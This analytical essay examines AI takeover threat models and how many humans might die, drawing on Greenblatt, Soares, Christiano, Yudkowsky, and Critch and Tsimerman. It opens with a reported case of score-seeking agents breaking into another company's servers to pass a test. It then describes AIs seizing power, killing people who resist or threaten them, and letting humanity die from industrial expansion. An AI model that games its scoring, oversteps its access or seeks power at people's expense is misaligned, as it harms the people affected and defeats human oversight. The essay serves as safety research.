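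A capable score-seeker might still never take such a drastic step, because training hadn't taught it anything like that. The attack is some evidence against this. If OpenAI never rewarded a model for breaking into another company to pass a test, then these agents extended what they had learned to something new and serious. It is unclear how new it was, because OpenAI's models had been setting up unauthorised message boards in training since at least May. The attack was also close to the assigned task, since OpenAI had asked the agents to hack a different target, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Hacking an unassigned server doesn't show that an agent would also target people, and these agents gave up their plan to email a researcher.

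Score-seeking could also lead to disaster without any agent deciding to take over. If people relied on score-seekers to make the next generation of AI safe, they might get research that was wrong but looked successful to whoever graded it. Penalising the break-ins that people notice would not be enough, because a score-seeker would learn that those methods lower its score and look for others, much as the AI in version (c) looks for another poison once a filter has caught the first. Telling the agents how OpenAI would really score them might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would also have given them a strong reason to submit the answers they had got by cheating.

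## Humanity dying from an AI's industrial expansion

The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to get access to one company's computers. An AI with a larger goal might try to use the whole planet's energy and materials, which people also need to stay alive. Everyone might die as a result, even though the AI never planned to kill people. It might build mines, power stations, factories and computers, and use them to build more. Waste heat from this industry might eventually boil the oceans. Solar panels might cover the farmland, and machines might take living things apart for energy and materials.

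The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of disaster *infrastructure profusion* in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, describes it as an AI turning most of the available resources into infrastructure for some goal, at people's expense. Bostrom's examples include an AI that makes paperclips and one that fills the world with computers to try to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. A modest goal doesn't necessarily prevent this. An AI that only has to make ten paperclips can never be completely sure it has done so, so it always gains more by building better ways to check than by stopping.

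The same summary quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who asks why intelligent robots would want to "depose their masters, massacre bystanders, or take over the world". He thinks people who fear this are projecting an aggressive male psychology onto machines. That may be a fair criticism of some stories about AI, but infrastructure profusion doesn't require aggression. The AI working on the Riemann hypothesis would kill bystanders as a side effect of building computers where they live.

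The story has two main versions. In one, a single AI, or a group of AIs acting together, takes full control and then expands. In the other, nobody takes over. Critch and Tsimerman imagine an example of the second, a machine economy in which solar panels replace crops and most people starve. It starts with robots that people find useful and often befriend. Some governments grant robots legal rights and let them stand for office. Robots come to do almost all the work and most of the buying, so markets grow but people don't share in the growth. Some regions also fill with pollution that poisons people but doesn't harm machines. Within a few years of the end of farming, most of the remaining people are dead.

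### Three causes of death after a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, estimates how many people would die in the version with a takeover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* sets out his reasoning, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, without getting it through bargains with people that they mostly keep. He then separates deaths by what causes them:

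| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people helps the AIs to win or keep power. | 25% of people on average | 5% | A takeover, and no extinction from expansion |
| Industrial expansion kills people. | 25% chance that a high fraction die; about 30% of people on average | 15% | A takeover |
| The AIs want people dead, or changed in a way that amounts to death. | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% | A takeover |

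From these, he estimates about a 25% chance of extinction, with about half of the people now alive dying on average. None of these figures is an estimate of how likely a takeover is.

Greenblatt has since become more pessimistic about expansion. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates perhaps a 35% chance that it kills more than half of humanity and perhaps a 25% chance that it effectively causes extinction. Part of the change comes from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. He counts remaking someone's mind without their informed consent as death, but not *uploading* (copying a person's brain into a computer that runs it) if the person would accept it on reflection.

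Greenblatt's three causes of death only partly match the distinction between means, side effects and ends. Deaths that help the AIs win are a means, and deaths they want for their own sake are an end. But his category for industrial expansion includes both side effects and means. It covers people who die because the oceans boil, and also people whom the AIs kill "to the extent they mildly get in the way". Killing someone because they are in the way is a means, even if the AI gains little by it. His 25% estimate is for expansion killing a large part of humanity in either way, so the chance that so many deaths would be side effects must be lower.

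### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt thinks that expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had all the power and no reason to keep people alive. He thinks people's actual chances are better because the AIs would give up very little by keeping them alive. The AIs could build at full speed until they had enough industry to make shelters, then move everyone inside and keep building. He estimates that this would delay them by less than a year, and probably less than a month.

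An AI that sets out later can collect fewer galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is moving distant ones permanently out of reach. Greenblatt estimates that the loss from a delay would probably be well under one billionth of all the resources that the AIs could eventually use. Preserving the Earth itself would take more resources than building shelters, but probably still less than a billionth of the total. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth.

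His estimate of a 25% chance that people die in the expansion starts from an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep them alive. The AIs might care slightly about people because of how they were trained, or expect a reward from some other civilisation that cares. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that people survive. He then raises this to 75%, because the AIs might care a great deal or might not want to expand quickly.

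Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* explains only why a *completely* indifferent AI would kill people. Greenblatt accepts that it would, so the essay doesn't contradict the point above, although it seems to. When critics suggested that a real AI might care slightly, Soares replied that the essay was not about that.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) makes a similarly narrow argument against the view that an AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. If an AI enclosed the sun to collect its energy, leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but wouldn't send the money unless he wanted to, and Yudkowsky argues that the same is true of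 an AI leaving the gap.

People also couldn't count on buying the sunlight. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that this assumes both countries continue to exist. It doesn't follow that people could use a given amount of sunlight to make something an AI would value more than the sunlight.

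Soares and Christiano largely agree that an AI wouldn't spare humanity just because doing so would take few resources. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care a little about humans. Soares is pessimistic, while Christiano thinks there are many plausible ways for an AI to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than this on odd goals, including treating fictional characters well.

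### Caring about people by share or by size

A commenter on Greenblatt's post questions whether an AI that cares slightly about humans would give up a small share of its resources for them. Suppose that preserving the Earth means losing one galaxy out of the billion that an AI could otherwise reach. That galaxy may contain a hundred billion stars, and an AI could do a great deal with them, even though they are only a billionth of the total.

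Two AIs could both care slightly about people and still choose differently. One values humanity as much as a thousand stars, so it would give up that many to save everyone, but not a whole galaxy, however many other galaxies it had. The other sets aside a millionth of whatever it owns for people. With a billion galaxies in reach, it would set aside a thousand, so it would readily leave people the Earth.

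Greenblatt replies that he means the second kind of caring, which he considers fairly natural. He says that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics answer that this insensitivity to scale is a human quirk that a superintelligent AI is unlikely to share.

People do show that minds of this kind are possible, but no person has ever been offered a galaxy. Yudkowsky makes the same point about people who seem to have no ambition to rule the world, and it also applies to people who seem too decent to kill for it. Until someone knows how an AI's concern for people would change as its wealth grew, we can't tell from the figure of a billionth whether it would give up that much.

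Even an AI with the right kind of concern might not act on it. Greenblatt lists several ways this could happen:

- The AI is impatient, so that a month's delay costs it far more than a billionth of what it wants.
- Several AIs are racing one another, and any that stops to build shelters falls behind.
- The AI never gets round to it. Large organisations seldom do a good job of pursuing tiny goals unrelated to the rest of their work, and the same could be true of an AI.

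In the last case, a reminder might be enough to save everybody.

### Heat, land and people in the way

In the takeover version, the AI is clearly seeking power. It wants energy, land and factories because they help it achieve its goal, whatever that is. It may or may not also seek the deaths. If the deaths don't help it achieve that goal, this is power-seeking with incidental harm, like the case of the AI that cut off a hospital's electricity while securing its own.

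The foresight test gives a simple answer. An AI capable of rebuilding a planet would know that people can't live on a boiling one, so it would be practically certain that they would die. It therefore intends all the deaths from expansion, obliquely if not directly. The indifference test also treats them alike, because an AI that gives people's lives no weight does so whether it is heating the air or clearing a building site. Neither test separates one death from another, whereas the dependence test gives different answers depending on how people die:

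| How people die | Dependence test | What would save them, if it cost the AI nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Waste heat makes the Earth unliveable. | A side effect | Shelters |
| Solar panels cover the fields that fed them. | Clearing the fields is a means. The hunger is a side effect. | Food from somewhere else |
| The AI drives them out of a town it wants to build on, and they die of exposure. | Driving them out is a means. Their deaths are a side effect. | Somewhere else to live |
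| They wander into building sites and damage equipment, so the AI kills them. | Stopping them is a means, and killing them is how the AI does it. | A fence |
| Machines burn their bodies for fuel. | Using their bodies is a means. | Bodies that cost more to collect than they yield as fuel |

In the last row, offering the AI another fuel isn't enough. Soares points out that an indifferent AI with access to the sun can take both the sun's energy and the energy in living things, so it has no reason to choose.

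The deaths from heat are the clearest side effect. If everyone moved into shelters that somebody else had built, the expansion would still go as planned, and the AI would have no reason to break in. An AI that drives people out of a town needs them gone but gains nothing more if they die, so their settling happily elsewhere would suit its goals just as well. But it would resist them if they tried to come back.

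McMahan's account of harmful intentions distinguishes between two ways an AI might kill people in pursuit of electricity. It might drive them out of their town, or it might cover the fields that feed them with solar panels. In the first case, the AI intends to remove the residents and knows that this will probably kill them, so it does the suspect kind of harm. In the second, the AI has plans only for the fields. It may never think about the people who ate the crops, or it may know who they were but have no use for that information. It would be strange to trust the second AI more because its victims didn't live on the land it wanted.

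Even the deaths from heat might help the AI a little. They could then count as intended under the formal definition of intention, as the town's deaths did when they saved the plant some water.

The dependence test can give a misleading impression of the danger to people who are only mildly in the way. Suppose an AI is building in two regions and decides what to do in each separately. In one, people keep wandering into its building sites. It could kill them without using any resources, or use 1 unit of resources to fence them out. In the other, the heat will kill everyone unless the AI uses 5 units to build shelters. If it is willing to use up to 3 units to save the people in each region, it builds the fence but not the shelters, so the people who were in its way survive and those in the other region die.

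An AI may avoid killing people deliberately but still let them die as a side effect of its industrial expansion. An agent that needs to cause a harm is usually harder to stop than one that tolerates it, but this depends on how much the agent gains from the harm. An AI that kills people only to save the cost of a fence has very little need to kill them. Providing the fence would be enough to stop it, but a fence wouldn't help people who are dying from the heat its industry produces.

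### A famine that no company chose

The tests are harder to apply to the machine economy because there is no single agent whose reasons we can examine. Suppose a company run by machines covers one farm with solar panels to sell electricity. The hunger that follows doesn't increase its sales, so the dependence test classifies the hunger as a side effect, as it would for every company that covers a farm.

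The foresight test doesn't work well here. The company may be certain that a famine is coming, but if it hadn't bought the farm, another company would have. Ashton's condition for oblique intent uses the probability of the harm given the agent's action. Taken by itself, that condition would also cover a toy manufacturer that knew about the famine and kept making toys, since the famine is just as likely given that it makes toys.

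If we count only companies that *caused* the famine, perhaps none qualify, because no single company's absence would have prevented it. Each may have hastened the deaths of the few people who relied on its farm. So either far too many companies count as having intended the famine or none do, even if every one of them foresaw it.

We also can't conclude from the famine that the companies were indifferent to people. Suppose each company would lose a billionth of its eventual resources if they all waited a month in order to build shelters, but would lose a tenth to its rivals if it waited alone. A company willing to give up a millionth to spare people would join an agreement to wait, but it wouldn't wait alone. Competition makes the loss from sparing people a hundred million times larger, without changing what any company wants.

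Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs, rather than pure indifference, is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Expanding a few days faster would gain the AIs almost nothing as a group, but it could win one of them a much larger share of the resources. Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. One commenter on Soares's essay adds that the AIs might easily reach an agreement that leaves people out. With an agreement, saving people would take few resources, but at least one party would still have to ask for it.

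It is debatable whether this version involves power-seeking at all. The machines in Critch and Tsimerman's story gather resources, but mostly through work, trade and elections, and people agreed to many of the steps. The story is closer to the passive loss of control that Uuk and colleagues describe, in which people hand over more and more decisions, than to an AI escaping from its developers. Carlsmith offered the reassurance that AIs that don't seek power won't fight to keep what they have when people step in. The machines in this story do fight, and by the time people try to take back control, the machines have an economy to defend and can easily win.

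### How Critch and Tsimerman classify the famine

Critch and Tsimerman classify disasters that kill all or almost all humans first by whether the killing was intentional. They then divide the intentional disasters by whether states, institutions, individuals or an AI had the intent to kill. They class the machine economy as unintentional.

Calling the deaths a side effect assumes a narrow idea of intent. Sidgwick would have said that if the machines knew people would starve, they intended it. The label also needs an exception for the violent protesters, whom the machines kill on purpose.

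A footnote to the taxonomy complicates this. Critch and Tsimerman count a disaster as intentional even if the original intent was to kill only some people, as long as almost everyone dies *as a result*. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, and say that if a single murder causes mass killing as collateral damage, the whole killing counts as murder.

The rule covers Critch and Tsimerman's own example only if the protests could have worked. In the story, people have no economic or political power and robots greatly outnumber them. If the protests were hopeless, the famine would have happened anyway, so almost everyone died because farming ended, not because the machines killed the protesters. The scenario is then unintentional, as Critch and Tsimerman say. But if the protesters might have won back some farmland, killing them allowed the famine to continue, and the rule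 would make the whole disaster intentional.

In both readings, the machines covered the fields for profit and killed the protesters for being a nuisance. Their motives are the same, but the label changes with the protesters' strength, which is a strange basis for a judgement about intent.

The rule may still be reasonable for assigning blame, since a murderer shouldn't benefit from having caused more deaths than planned, but it is less useful for understanding what a system wanted. Suppose an AI kills a thousand engineers who could have switched it off, and heat from its factories later kills everyone else. If the engineers would have stopped the factories, all the deaths are intentional under the rule. Under the dependence test, the AI sought the engineers' deaths, or at least their removal, and the other eight billion or so deaths were incidental. Protecting the engineers would have meant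 hiding them, while everyone else needed shelter from the heat.

Another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios shows how close the two categories are. After a war, the victorious AIs build an economy that doesn't need people, then harvest living things, "including humans, as building materials and fuel". Critch and Tsimerman class this as intentional. These AIs are no more hostile than the machines in the famine scenario, and had even made the survivors' lives pleasant for a while. The difference is that they harvest people too. If they had harvested only the plants and animals, the survivors would have starved, and the two scenarios would have ended in much the same way.

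### When people fight back

One objection to this scenario is that it assumes people would be surprisingly passive. If the oceans were about to boil, people would presumably attack the machines responsible with whatever they had left. If the attack failed, the AI would have a reason to kill them that it didn't have before. An AI is therefore unlikely to kill billions of people purely by neglect. For neglect alone to kill them, the AI would have to disarm humanity almost instantly, and care enough about people not to kill them in the process but not enough to save them from its factories afterwards.

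That combination does sound unlikely, but an AI could avoid killing people during a takeover for reasons other than caring about them. Greenblatt suggests that it might need human allies for a while. Discussing *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AIs gradually build up their control, he argues that killing many people early on would only have risked a stronger response, and that by the end it made almost no difference to the AIs' chances. He adds that military coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Some of his critics reply that coup leaders usually want a population to rule or fear foreign sanctions, and that an AI with its own robots would have neither concern.

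The threat people pose to the AI matters more than how peacefully it took over. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and could remove them all at once by releasing a lethal virus as soon as it had enough robots. The AI would then be killing people for its own security, before heat from its factories had any effect.

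A far more powerful AI would have less reason to kill people to stop them from interfering. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to well under one in a billion. Another commenter on Soares's essay adds that such an AI could assign several robot guards to every living person. Soares may be right that killing people would still be easier than controlling them, but if both take almost no resources, even a very slight preference about whether people live could decide which the AI does.

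The objection is most convincing for an AI that is powerful enough to start ruining the planet but not powerful enough to ignore the people on it. The first people would die of heat or hunger, as a side effect of the expansion. Others would then fight back, and the AI would kill them for it. It would have no such reason to pursue people who couldn't threaten it, although the heat would reach them eventually. Greenblatt asks how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%, and the answer depends on what the survivors could still do.

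A far-sighted AI that can predict that the oceans will boil can also predict how people will react, so it would plan for a war from the start. Suppose that a war would take 10 units of its resources, shelters for everyone would take 5, and a surprise pandemic would take 1. If the AI is indifferent to people, it chooses the pandemic. But if the pandemic might fail and leave it fighting the survivors, the expected use of resources could rise from 1 to 6, and the shelters would become the better choice. The prospect of resistance can therefore give an indifferent AI a motive either to kill people or to protect them.

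If the AI starts a pandemic because people would object to its factories, it is killing them deliberately, even though nobody has resisted yet and it has no other interest in them. The oceans might boil some years later, when nobody is left to die. In Greenblatt's terms, these deaths would then result from keeping power rather than from expansion. An observer who found only the factories and the dry seabed would probably attribute them to expansion.
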